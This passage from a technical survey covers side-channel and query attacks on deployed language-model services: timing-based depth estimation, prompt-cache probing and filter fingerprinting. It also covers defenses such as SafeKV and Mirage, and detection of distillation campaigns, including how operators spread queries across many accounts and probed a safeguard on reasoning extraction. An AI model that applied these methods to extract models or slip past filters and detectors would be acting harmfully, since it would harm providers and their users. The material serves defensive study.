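where α is a fixed delay and β depends on the speed of the hardware and software. They measure the time at many prompt lengths and plot it against ℓ². The slope of the line is β · L · d. Reference models with known designs provide β and the first stage provides d, which leaves only L.

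Suppose a known model has 32 layers, and an unknown model with the same hidden dimension has a slope 1.5 times as steep. The estimated depth of the unknown model is then 48 layers. If it runs on hardware that is twice as fast, its slope will be half as steep, and the same calculation will give 24. Timing alone therefore can't distinguish a shallow model from a deeper one on faster hardware. The estimate also depends on the hidden dimension d, so if the value used for d is 20% too low, the estimated depth will be 25% too high.

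Ellis and colleagues tested the attack on 32 open models. The estimated hidden dimension was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with at least 3 billion weights, the average error was about 50% for both depth and total size, even when the calculation used the true hidden dimension. With an error that large, a 32-layer model could be estimated to have 16 or 48 layers. The best cases were much closer, with errors of about 16% in depth and 14% in total size for Qwen2.5-7B.

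With a correction for hardware speed, the errors stayed near 50% when the reference models ran on one type of Nvidia processor and the target on another. But the correction requires timings from several models on the target's system, and it assumes that the hardware speeds up all of them by the same factor. The Qwen3.5 models needed a separate line relating response time to size because most of their layers use a form of attention that takes less compute, so an outsider would have to know a model's family before estimating its size.

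A commercial service would be harder to measure than the models in these tests. Ellis and colleagues sent one request at a time to a model on a dedicated processor, with prompts made by repeating a fixed passage. On a service that caches prompts, many of these requests would be cache hits, so an outsider would have to begin each prompt differently. The first stage also needs at least one logprob per response, which many of the strongest models no longer return. Without the hidden dimension d, the timings give at best the product of d and the model's depth.

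At a dollar per million tokens, the timing stage would cost $10 for its 10 million tokens. Finding the hidden dimension typically took about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000.

#### Why speed is a poor guide to total size

To get from depth to the total number of weights, Ellis and colleagues assume a design like that of Meta's Llama models. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, and ignoring some very small terms, their formula becomes

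number of weights ≈ 2 · V · d + 13 · L · d²,

where V is the vocabulary size. For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 128,256 tokens, this gives 8.0 billion, which is correct. For Qwen3-30B-A3B it gives about 3.2 billion, although that model has 30.5 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only a few of its blocks of weights, the experts. Ellis and colleagues looked up a model's real proportions where they could, but an outsider can't do that for a secret model.

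Response time also doesn't reliably reveal a model's total size. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 5 minutes to process 500 texts, while Gemma 4 31B, which has nearly the same total size, took about 29 minutes. The Qwen model uses only about 3 billion weights at a time. The paper leaves commercial APIs out of its speed comparison because their response times also depend on server load, queues and network delay.

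The research group Epoch AI has estimated the sizes of commercial models from their output speed and price. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), these estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so a model estimated at 100 billion weights could easily have 50 billion or 200 billion.

### Expert routing and hardware

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists mixture-of-experts models, along with networks that stop early on easy inputs, among the designs in which the amount of computation is determined during a request. In principle, timing could therefore show which experts handled a token, but the attacks that have done this needed access to the machine.

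*MoEcho* (2025) describes an attacker who shares a software library with the model on the same computer. The attacker pushes one memory page of each expert out of memory, waits for the model to process a token, and then times how long each page takes to load. A page that loads quickly belongs to an expert the model just used. *GATEBLEED* (2025) exploits the power-saving behavior of a processor's matrix unit to tell which of two experts a small test model has used. It reports 100% accuracy when one expert had 24 layers and the other had 10 to 16. Experts of equal size would be harder to distinguish this way.

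Traces of which experts a model selects mostly threaten users' privacy, since *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) reconstructs text from them. They don't reveal the experts' weights.

The words of a response can reveal the hardware better than its timing. Different processors add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. In one calculation whose exact answer is 1, an Nvidia A100 gives 0.99999994 and an H100 gives 0.99999905. Such errors build up in a language model and occasionally change a word. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that are sensitive to small errors, including questions on which a model was nearly undecided, such as whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. When the model always chose its most likely token, as few as 113 prompts identified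 the serving software, the attention software and the type of processor without error. With random sampling, average accuracy for the processor fell to between 58% and 78%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three types.

Knowing the processor would narrow down β in the NightVision formula. But to identify it, Wimbauer and colleagues had to know which model was running and build a copy of every candidate system for comparison. They consider this infeasible for the proprietary systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

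## Reducing what each response reveals

A provider can make these attacks harder by revealing less in each response. It can return coarser answers, even out response times, add random errors or keep changing the filter. Each measure blocks some attacks but not others, and usually makes the service somewhat worse for honest users.

### Coarser answers and uniform refusals

Removing scores protects best against attacks that calculate weights. Recovering a language model's last layer became much more expensive once OpenAI and Google restricted logprobs and logit biases. But attacks that need only labels still work, such as the one that recovers a linear filter's weights by bisection.

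The harm from removing scores depends on who was using them. Proofpoint told its customers that they could drop the spam scores from their message headers without weakening the filter. But a developer who wants a stricter cutoff for a children's app needs some kind of score. Rounding the scores is a compromise. Four severity levels, like Microsoft's, carry at most 2 bits per category, far less than a precise score, and still let the developer choose a cutoff. However, they give an outsider three boundaries to map, compared with one for a yes-or-no verdict.

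The details of a refusal carry less information. Anthropic's API can return 13 distinguishable outcomes, which convey at most 3.7 bits per response. Returning only "answered" or "refused" would multiply the minimum number of queries by 3.7, which helps little against an attack that needs only a few hundred.

A better reason for providers to use one refusal message for everything may be to hide whether the filter or the model refused. A preset sentence with an ordinary status code isn't enough to hide this, because Hackett and Garraghan could still recognize such blocks by their wording and timing.

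To hide the difference, the service would have to replace the model's own refusals with the preset sentence too. It would need a classifier to recognize refusals, and some responses are ambiguous because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply. The service would also have to hold back the start of every streamed answer until the classifier had ruled out a refusal.

Even then, the outsider would see which requests fail. AP-Test, which identifies a filter by its false alarms, counts refusals regardless of which component produced them. A surrogate could still learn the combined behavior of the filter and the model, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to predict what gets through. Meanwhile, a developer whose harmless request fails can't tell whether to reword it, adjust a filter setting or switch to another model.

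### Evening out response times

A uniform message doesn't help if blocked requests get noticeably faster responses. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports an extreme case, using a model that classifies security logs behind the NeMo Guardrails toolkit. Requests that the input check blocked took about 0.5 seconds, while those that passed all checks took 10 to 15 seconds. To hide this gap, the service would have to hold each block message for about 10 seconds or more. A timer can do this with almost no computing, but it also delays the response to users whose requests were blocked by mistake.

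Filters also slow down the requests they allow. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites measured delays of 4 to 1,430 ms per turn across different guard models. The delay could help an outsider guess which filter is running, unless the provider slows every response to hide it.

Random delays are a poor way to hide timing differences. In the earlier example of a 50 ms difference, adding a random delay of up to 700 ms to every response would make users wait an extra 350 ms on average, but the outsider would need only about twice as many requests. Making the outsider send 100 times as many requests would take random delays of up to 7 seconds.

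Sending every response after the same fixed time would remove the timing signal completely, as long as no response took longer than that. But processing time grows with the length of the prompt, and NightVision uses this growth to estimate a model's depth. To hide it, the provider would have to take as long to answer a one-line question as to answer the longest prompt it accepts. Rounding each response time up to the next full second adds less delay, but the outsider can still detect the growth by finding the prompt lengths at which the response time goes from one second to two and from two to three.

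### Protecting a shared prompt cache

When customers share a prompt cache, a fast response can reveal that another customer recently sent the same text. The simplest solution is to give each customer a separate cache. After the caching audit, providers made changes including turning off cache sharing between organizations and updating their documentation. Gu and colleagues argue that caches for individual users remove this privacy leak completely, and they expect such caches to keep much of the speed benefit because different users are unlikely to send prompts with long identical beginnings.

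Whether this holds depends on the traffic. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured how much requests in three public datasets could reuse cached material. In a set of multi-turn chats, the reuse rate was 31% within one user's requests and 9% between users. In a set of prompts for many different tasks, it was 0% within users and 63% between them. Separate caches increased the time to first token by 2 to 9% for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights and by 8 to 39% for one with 70 billion.

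#### Sharing only harmless entries

Chu and colleagues built a system called SafeKV that shares only the cache entries it judges not to be sensitive. Every new entry starts out private, so only the user who created it can benefit from it. In the background, the system checks the text in up to three stages:

1. Fixed rules look for patterns such as email addresses and ID numbers, which takes about 0.1 ms.
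2. A small language model looks for less obvious personal information, in less than 125 ms on average.
3. If the small model is unsure, the main model decides, with the recent conversation as context. Fewer than 8% of requests reach this stage.

The system shares an entry only after these checks clear it. The requests themselves don't have to wait for the result.

A sensitive entry leaks if every stage misses it. Chu and colleagues calculate this probability as the product of the three miss rates, each measured on what the previous stages let through. If the rules miss 60% of sensitive entries, the small model misses 5% of those, and the main model misses 10% of the remainder, 0.3% of sensitive entries leak. But the main model checks only the entries the small model is unsure about. An entry that the small model confidently misjudges skips the third stage, so the real rate in this example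 could be as high as 3%.

As a second safeguard, SafeKV can make an entry private again if the pattern of access looks suspicious. To check this, it divides the number of different users by the number of cache hits. The paper gives two conflicting rules, one that reacts when this ratio rises and one that reacts when it falls. One account that probes an entry 100 times produces a ratio of 0.01, while 100 accounts that probe it once each produce a ratio of 1, so a rule that reacts only to low ratios would miss an attacker with many accounts.

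Chu and colleagues report an average defense success rate of over 94%, which they define as the share of probing periods in which the attacker could not reliably tell a hit on sensitive text from a miss. This rate doesn't measure how many secrets stayed safe. The failures probably cluster on entries that the checks misjudged, so most secrets may be well protected while a few are exposed until the safeguard reacts.

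SafeKV is slower than a fully shared cache but faster than separate ones. In multi-turn chats with DeepSeek-R1, separate caches increased the time to first token by 118% and SafeKV by 34%. With a Qwen model of 235 billion weights, the increases were 50% and 12%. Across all workloads, SafeKV processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as separate caches.

#### Making hits look like misses

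*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) leaves the whole cache shared and delays responses instead. Chu and colleagues had dismissed this approach because hits would have to take about as long as the slowest misses. That removes most of the benefit of a cache that can cut the time to first token by up to 73%. *Mirage* avoids much of this slowdown by delaying responses only when someone seems to be probing.

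They detect probing with a version of the counting argument. One response time reveals only a few bits, so an attacker who wants to recover a secret has to try many different continuations of the same text. The system works as follows:

1. For each account, it counts the different continuations that follow a sensitive beginning, such as the opening of a patient's record. Anonymous users share one count.
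2. The first continuation gets a response at full speed. If a second one follows soon after, the system locks that beginning for the account.
3. While the lock lasts, the system holds every response until at least a target time, which it sets high enough that about 97% of genuine misses would have been ready by then.

The system delays every token in the reply by the same amount. If it held back only the first token, the tokens generated during the delay would arrive in a burst. It also releases simultaneous responses in random order, because an attacker who sends many guesses at once could otherwise learn from which response returned first.

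Yan and Zhang prove a limit on what an attacker can learn, but only under three conditions. First, the system must have recognized the text as sensitive, counted all the guesses together and locked the text. Second, once the arrival time of the first token is known, the gaps between later tokens must reveal nothing more about whether the cache was hit. Third, for any set of first-token times, the probability that the time falls in that set must differ by at most δ between hits and misses. Each response then reveals at most δ bits, and no test of a single response can beat guessing by more than δ.

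The proof doesn't show that δ is small, so Yan and Zhang estimated it by training classifiers to separate delayed hits from misses. In their main test, with 20 timings per guess, the AUC was 0.53, which they convert to a δ of 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06. With that δ, the attacker needs about 17 guesses per bit. They acknowledge that a stronger classifier might find a larger difference. In another of their tests, on the gaps between tokens from a 14-billion-weight model, the AUC was 0.63. The same conversion gives a δ of 0.26, or about four guesses per bit, although part of that δ may be noise.

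The delays cost little in normal use. With the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, a first request for a sensitive text took 150 ms, compared with 149 ms without the defense, and rose to 418 ms during an attack. For public prompts, the median time to first token stayed within 1.5% of the unprotected system's. Yan and Zhang also compared their method with others when 64 customers shared one sensitive prompt on a nearly full server:

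| Defense | Secrets recovered in one attack | Time to first token on a busy server |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 542 ms |
| Separate caches | 1.0% | 1,858 ms |
| SafeKV | 0.5% | 1,777 ms |
| Mirage | 0.0% | 611 ms |

When customers send the same prompt, separate caches are slow because the server has to process it again for each customer. SafeKV does no better because it treats the prompt as sensitive and doesn't share it. Mirage delays responses, which leaves the processor free for other work, and under heavy load it handled about 1.6 times as many requests as separate caches.

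Allowing the first guess without a delay is a weakness, because a patient attacker could try one continuation, wait several minutes for the count to fall, and try the next. Under assumptions that favored the attacker, this recovered 76.5% of the secrets from a small model. Yan and Zhang consider the attack unrealistic because the secret would drop out of the cache during the long waits. Their argument is good if the cache keeps entries for 5 to 10 minutes, as Chu and colleagues list for OpenAI, but weaker if it keeps them for hours or days. The provider can also delay the first guess, but then every legitimate first request for a sensitive text takes 417 ms.

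#### What these defenses do for the architecture

All these defenses protect each customer's prompts from other customers, but they do much less to hide the model's design. The caching test that identified an OpenAI embedding model as decoder-only works with an outsider's own prompts in their own cache, so separate caches don't prevent it. SafeKV doesn't either, since users can always reuse their own cache entries. Mirage doesn't delay prompts that it classifies as public, so the test would probably still work against it. Mirage's delayed responses also imitate genuine cache misses, so they still take longer for longer prompts, which is the signal that NightVision measures.

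To hide this part of the architecture, Gu and colleagues suggest turning caching off or delaying every cache hit so that it takes as long as a miss. Delaying hits would take away the speed benefit for customers but still save the provider computation. A provider whose API reports how many tokens came from the cache, as DeepSeek's does, would also have to stop reporting that number. Since these changes would conceal at most 1 bit about the model's design, a provider has little reason to make them.

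### Adding random errors

A provider can also make the filter's answers unreliable on purpose. Suppose a filter reverses its decision at random in 10% of cases. The outsider can send the same prompt n times and go with the majority. If the reversals are independent and each has probability p, the Hoeffding bound, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

chance of a wrong majority ≤ e^(−2n(0.5 − p)²).

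For p = 0.1 and n = 25, the bound is e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. The exact probability is about 1 in 6 million, and nine repeats are enough to bring it below 1 in 1,000.

The noise also makes the filter much less effective. It blocks a tenth of the harmless requests that the filter would have allowed, and someone who sends a harmful request 22 times has a 90% chance of getting it through at least once. Raising p to 0.45 would force the outsider to repeat each prompt about 1,400 times to guarantee the same 1 in 1,000 by this bound, but the filter would then be hardly better than a coin toss.

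Adding the noise to the filter's internal score before comparing it with the threshold does less harm, because it changes mostly borderline decisions. It also makes it much harder to recover weights from labels, which requires very precise boundary points. If the noise follows a normal distribution, finding one point to within a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation takes about 16,000 queries, and the attack on the network with four hidden layers needed millions of such points. Training a surrogate doesn't require that precision, so ordinary copying would still work, with a few more errors near the boundary. Noise in scores that the service returns is also easy to remove, since averaging 100 repeated queries cuts it to a tenth.

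The provider can make repetition useless by computing the noise from the text and a secret key, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. But the outsider can then add a comma or replace a word with a synonym, and each variant gets its own random error. If the filter would otherwise treat 25 variants alike, a majority vote among them is as reliable as before. Trying variants also helps someone find a wording of a harmful request that gets through. The provider could give similar texts the same error, but a surrogate could then learn the errors as a stable part of the filter's behavior.

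### Changing the filter

If the filter changes often, as Proofpoint's spam rules did, a copy can soon go out of date. Yao and colleagues suggest this as a defense against their own attack, along with withholding or obscuring the responses to unusual queries, but they tested neither. (They also suggest monitoring for suspicious sequences of queries, which is a different kind of defense.)

How much changing the filter helps depends on how different the versions are. If a surrogate agrees with the old filter on 95% of inputs and the new filter differs from the old one on 2%, the surrogate still agrees with the new filter on at least 93%. The outsider can also start the next copy from that surrogate, which should take fewer queries. Yao and colleagues give $85 as their upper limit for the cost of a copy, so even starting from scratch every month would cost only about $1,000 a year.

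Larger changes make the filter worse. When two versions disagree about whether to block an input, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 10% of inputs, their average error rate across all inputs is therefore at least 5%. The provider can avoid this only by changing decisions for which there is no clear right answer. Users would then find that a prompt that worked on Monday fails on Tuesday, and developers would have to keep retesting their products.

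Picking one of several filters at random for each request has the same problem as adding random noise, because an attacker can resend a harmful prompt until it reaches a filter that allows it. These changes don't affect the model behind the filter, so its tokenizer, architecture and weights remain as exposed as before.

### The conflict with transparency

Most of these defenses also hide information that users and auditors need. Someone whose harmless question about medication is rejected needs to know whether to reword it or complain. A company that pays for a filter needs to know how much the filter contributes, which varied widely in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues present their method for identifying filters as a way to audit deployed safety systems, but if a service concealed its filter completely, neither auditors nor attackers could identify it. Gu and colleagues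 want providers to disclose how they share caches, so that a company could, for example, put employees with access to confidential data into a separate organization.

Secrecy also has benefits, because an attacker who doesn't know which component refused may waste queries adapting a prompt to defeat the wrong one, as Hackett and Garraghan point out. But they also advise companies to make sure they can reliably distinguish their filter's blocks from the model's refusals. A company can do this with internal records, without showing the difference to everyone.

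Some details are much more useful to an attacker than others. Telling users that a request was refused for cybersecurity reasons reveals little, because someone who asked about malware could have guessed that. Naming the component that refused gives the attacker clean examples for training a surrogate of the filter, and revealing the score shows how close each attempt came to passing. A sensible default would be to give every user the broad category and a way to appeal, but withhold the score and the component's name.

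The provider can log the details it leaves out of its responses. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents that logs each decision with the rule it applied, the policy version and the time it took. Its routine statistics don't contain the text of prompts or responses. A service could also attach a random reference number to each refusal. Outsiders would learn nothing from the number, but support staff could use it to look up the full reason when a user appeals.

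Verified auditors could get the detailed reasons directly, under a contract that limits how many queries they send and what they publish. But someone has to decide who qualifies. A provider might turn away its critics, and an attacker might get hold of an approved account. Independent researchers who work without asking permission, as Parikh did when he discovered a mislabeled model on OpenRouter, would still see only what ordinary customers see.

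Auditors also need to know that the system they examine is the one the public uses. They could send requests from ordinary accounts and later ask the provider for the records by reference number. If the provider had published a cryptographic fingerprint of each filter version in advance, it couldn't swap in a different filter without detection. The auditors could then rerun a random sample of the requests on the fingerprinted version and compare the decisions. If the deployed filter differed from that version on 2% of requests, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one difference. If the filter adds noise or changes often, the provider would also have to record the version and random values used for each decision.

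A less demanding option is for a provider to publish summaries, such as how often its filter blocks harmless requests, or to release the details of old versions once it has replaced them. *Persona Guardrail* notes that estimating a filter's errors requires examples for which the right decision is known, so block rates alone would not be enough. An outside group could supply those examples and keep them secret until the test, so that the provider couldn't tune the filter to pass.

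## Detecting probing across many queries

A provider can also leave its responses unchanged and watch for the pattern of queries that an attack needs. One question about a favorite color looks innocent, but extracting GPT-2's vocabulary took about 820 million such questions. Most of these attacks need many related queries because each response reveals only a few bits, and a stateful filter can look for the relation between those queries.

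Detecting probing across many queries works best against the longest attacks. Recovering a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons took 5.3 billion queries, many of them tiny variations on one another. Parikh's method, however, can often identify a language model from forty one-word answers, which would be hard to pick out of ordinary chat.

### What detectors measure

Similarity between queries is the simplest thing to measure. A filter can store a fingerprint of every image it receives, computed so that a small change to the image barely changes the fingerprint, and compare each new fingerprint with the stored ones. This would reveal the attacks on image preparation, because they send near-identical pictures.

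Other detectors examine the distribution of a client's inputs. An early example is PRADA, which Mika Juuti and colleagues published in 2019 to detect model extraction. For each new input, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier input from the same client that got the same label. Juuti and colleagues assumed that an honest client's distances roughly follow a bell curve, so PRADA raises an alarm when a client's distances deviate too far from one. An outsider who bisects toward a decision boundary produces distances such as 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which don't follow a bell curve.

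Honest traffic can be irregular too. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) applied PRADA's statistical test to several features of simulated honest traffic, and every feature that varied failed it. Those features differ from the distances PRADA measures, but an honest user who uploads the frames of a video would also produce unusual distances. An outsider can also mix in ordinary inputs until the distances look normal, though this takes extra queries.

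A detector for text can count how many variants of the same opening come from one account, as Mirage does to protect a shared prompt cache. Rewording a request defeats a simple comparison of characters, so a detector for chatbots also has to recognize requests with the same purpose but different wording.

### What AI companies have disclosed

Since early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published several accounts of large-scale distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times, from hundreds of coordinated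 accounts.

Anthropic looks for high volume concentrated in a few areas, repetitive structure, content valuable for training, and links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

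The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's campaign at over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization and act against all of them together, because banned accounts are quickly replaced. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI also bans whole networks of linked accounts, in some weeks tens of thousands of accounts.

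These campaigns aimed to imitate the models' capabilities. Many tried to extract a model's reasoning, the intermediate text it writes before its answer, which the companies hide or summarize. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 30, 2026) describes operators who extracted protected reasoning by manipulating interactions with the model, without breaking its encryption or entering a database. Such text helps train a surrogate, but it doesn't contain the original's weights or layer sizes.

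In one episode, an unnamed lab probed a safeguard by sending over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude's defenses rejected the vast majority, but the responses showed the lab which techniques worked, and it then used those in a larger campaign. Such a sequence should be fairly easy to detect if it comes from one account, since few honest customers keep trying new wordings while most of their requests are refused.

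Detectors built to catch distillation may miss attempts to infer a model's design, because the two use different prompts. A distiller wants good answers to useful tasks, so the prompts resemble professional work. The prompt-cache audit uses random letters, and NightVision uses nonsense prompts. Both are easy to spot, but only if the detector looks for them.

The companies' evidence is also hard to check from outside. OpenAI linked part of the campaign it disrupted to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said that early evidence suggested the data distillers harvest had fallen by around 90 to 99%. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, quotes the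 figure in terms of reasoning tokens. The figure covers only what Anthropic can measure, so a campaign that its detectors never noticed wouldn't appear in either the earlier total or the later one.

### Spreading queries over many accounts

If a detector keeps a separate history for each account, an outsider can evade it by spreading queries across many accounts. Suppose it raises an alarm at the thousandth related query. An outsider with 24,000 accounts can send 999 queries from each, or about 24 million, without setting it off. AP-Test's 400 queries could come from 400 accounts that send one each. The 5.3 billion queries for the small network would still take more than 5 million accounts, so even a weak detector makes that attack much harder.

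In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many users. When Debenedetti and colleagues reviewed the detectors for model extraction in 2023, none combined queries across users, so all were vulnerable to this attack.

The disclosed campaigns show how thinly operators can spread traffic across accounts. On its busiest days, Alibaba's campaign averaged roughly 850 exchanges per account, which might look like traffic from a busy software team. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Those requests came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model, so their content was ordinary and only the links between the accounts could reveal the operation.

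Pooling all of one company's accounts may not be enough either. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes operations spread over several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any single point. If one route is blocked, the software automatically switches to another. Some requests pass through resellers that obscure who sent them. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, which helps, but each still sees only part of the traffic directly.

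#### A test with 10,000 identities

*SwarmReconGuard*, from October 2026, measures how well a service can detect distributed probing from its traffic alone. Tavakkoli and colleagues built a simulated municipal service with tickets, permits and diagnostic pages, and had 10 to 10,000 scripted identities send it only three requests each. Neither the target nor the clients were AI systems, so the error rates may not carry over to a chatbot.

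Tavakkoli and colleagues studied four kinds of honest traffic and seven kinds of attack. They trained the detectors on two of the attacks and kept the other five for testing. The detectors examined batches of up to 64 requests, pooled across all identities. Their measurements included how many of the requests were new, how much of the service the requests covered and how evenly the requests were spaced over it.

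One detector scores each batch by how much better it fits the known attacks than honest traffic:

Λ = log p(batch | attack) − log p(batch | honest).

Another, called CUSUM, adds up these scores over time but never lets the total fall below zero:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + Λ_t).

Suppose the alarm goes off at a total of 10. A batch that scores 0.5 won't trigger it alone, but twenty such batches in a row will. Batches from honest users usually score below zero, so their total keeps returning to zero. A third detector, hybrid CUSUM, accumulates a mixture of evidence types.

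| Detector | Known attacks detected | New attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-batch score | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| CUSUM | 75% | 20.5% | 1.25% |
| Hybrid CUSUM | 48.75% | 21.5% | 0.625% |

(The single-batch detector in the table uses a simpler version of the score than the one that CUSUM adds up.)

If the study had tested only known attacks, the first row would suggest that the problem was solved. The new attacks differed fairly little from the known ones. One skipped the diagnostic pages, another added delays, and a third hid its requests among honest traffic that made up 80% of the total. A real outsider can make any of these changes, so the column for new attacks is the better guide to performance.

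Hybrid CUSUM detected larger groups more easily. It was ineffective against groups of 10 or 100 identities, but detected 31% of attacks with 1,000 identities and 86% with 10,000. It had no false alarms at the largest size, but this was based on only 40 honest runs. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 7% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 40 runs.

Tavakkoli and colleagues also give a limit that applies to every detector of this kind. If honest and hostile traffic are equally likely, the best possible accuracy is

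½ × (1 + TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of traffic give to any event. If TV is 0.1, no detector can be right more than 55% of the time. If an outsider's traffic has exactly the same distribution as honest traffic, TV is 0 and detection is no better than guessing. The provider then needs other information, such as verified identities, or has to reveal less in each response.

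### The leak from a shared history

Combining queries from all users creates a problem, because one user's queries then affect the responses another user gets. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this with a published filter meant to stop people from finding images that fool a classifier. People search for such images by sending many slightly altered copies of a picture, so the filter stores a fingerprint of every image from every user and rejects any new image that closely resembles an earlier one.

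The researchers took 2,000 small photographs from a standard research collection and submitted 1,000 of them to stand in for other people's uploads. Then, acting as the attacker, they sent all 2,000 and predicted that the rejected ones were those already uploaded. The filter rejected all 1,000 of the previously submitted photographs and none of the others, so the prediction was right for every image.

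The attacker must already have the image, or something very close to it, because the filter can only confirm a guess. A rejection shows that somebody sent the image but not who. This can still do harm, since someone with a copy of a leaked medical scan could learn whether anyone had uploaded it to a diagnostic service. The attacker gets only one clean attempt per image, because the attempt itself enters the history.

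This leak exposes the filter's design but not the classifier's architecture or weights. An outsider can upload a new picture from one account, then from another. If the service accepts the first upload and rejects the second, its filter probably pools queries across accounts. The outsider could also alter the second picture by varying amounts to estimate how similar two images must be for the filter to react.

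#### A random threshold

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest a possible improvement for future work. The filter could pick a random threshold T and reject an image only after it has seen T similar ones.

Suppose the filter draws a secret T between 1 and 10 for each group of similar images. The outsider uploads a photograph repeatedly and notes when the filter first rejects it. If nobody else has sent the photograph, the first rejection is equally likely to come at any upload from the second to the eleventh. If one other user has sent it once, the first rejection is equally likely to come at any upload from the first to the tenth. Only a first rejection at the first or the eleventh upload distinguishes the two cases, so TV is 0.1, and the outsider's accuracy falls from 100% to 55%.

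Security suffers little, since identifying a central crop took 52 queries on average and the filter would still act after at most ten similar images. But privacy sometimes fails completely, which the average accuracy does not show. If another user has sent the photograph once, the filter has a one in ten chance of rejecting the outsider's first upload, which would prove that someone had already sent it. If others have sent it five times, the chance is one in two. The threshold also has to differ between images. If the whole service used a single threshold T, the outsider could measure it with their own picture and then work out how often others had sent the target.

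A provider can avoid much of this leak by answering every query normally, analyzing the pooled history privately, and banning linked accounts later. This makes it harder for the outsider to connect a ban to a particular image, but it also lets them keep collecting responses until they are banned.

### How many honest users a detector flags

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's distillation classifiers. The effect of even such a low rate depends on how many users are honest and how many are attackers.

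The same detector can justify automatic bans for mass distillation but not for rare kinds of probing. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of a million honest users flags 1,000 of them. If another 100 accounts probe the model's internals and the detector catches every one, 91% of the 1,100 flagged accounts are innocent. If there are instead 24,000 distillation accounts, as in Anthropic's February disclosure, and the detector catches 90% of them, it flags 21,600 guilty accounts along with the 1,000 innocent ones, so 96% of the flagged accounts are guilty.

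It also matters whether the 0.1% refers to users or to requests. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a developer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one. A million users who send 20 requests each would set off about 20,000 false alarms.

Requiring two alarms before a ban would nearly eliminate wrongful bans if false alarms were independent, but they usually aren't. A company that tests chatbots or labels data sends repetitive, unusual prompts every day, so it would probably trigger the detector repeatedly. Banning whole networks makes each mistake affect more customers, because honest ones may share a reseller or an office connection with a suspicious account.

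Milder responses reduce the harm to honest users. When Anthropic sees signs such as unauthorized resale, it can ask users to verify their identity and ban only those who fail. An honest user then loses some time and privacy instead of the account. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic may charge for a blocked request even though the customer gets no answer, so a mistaken block can still cost money.
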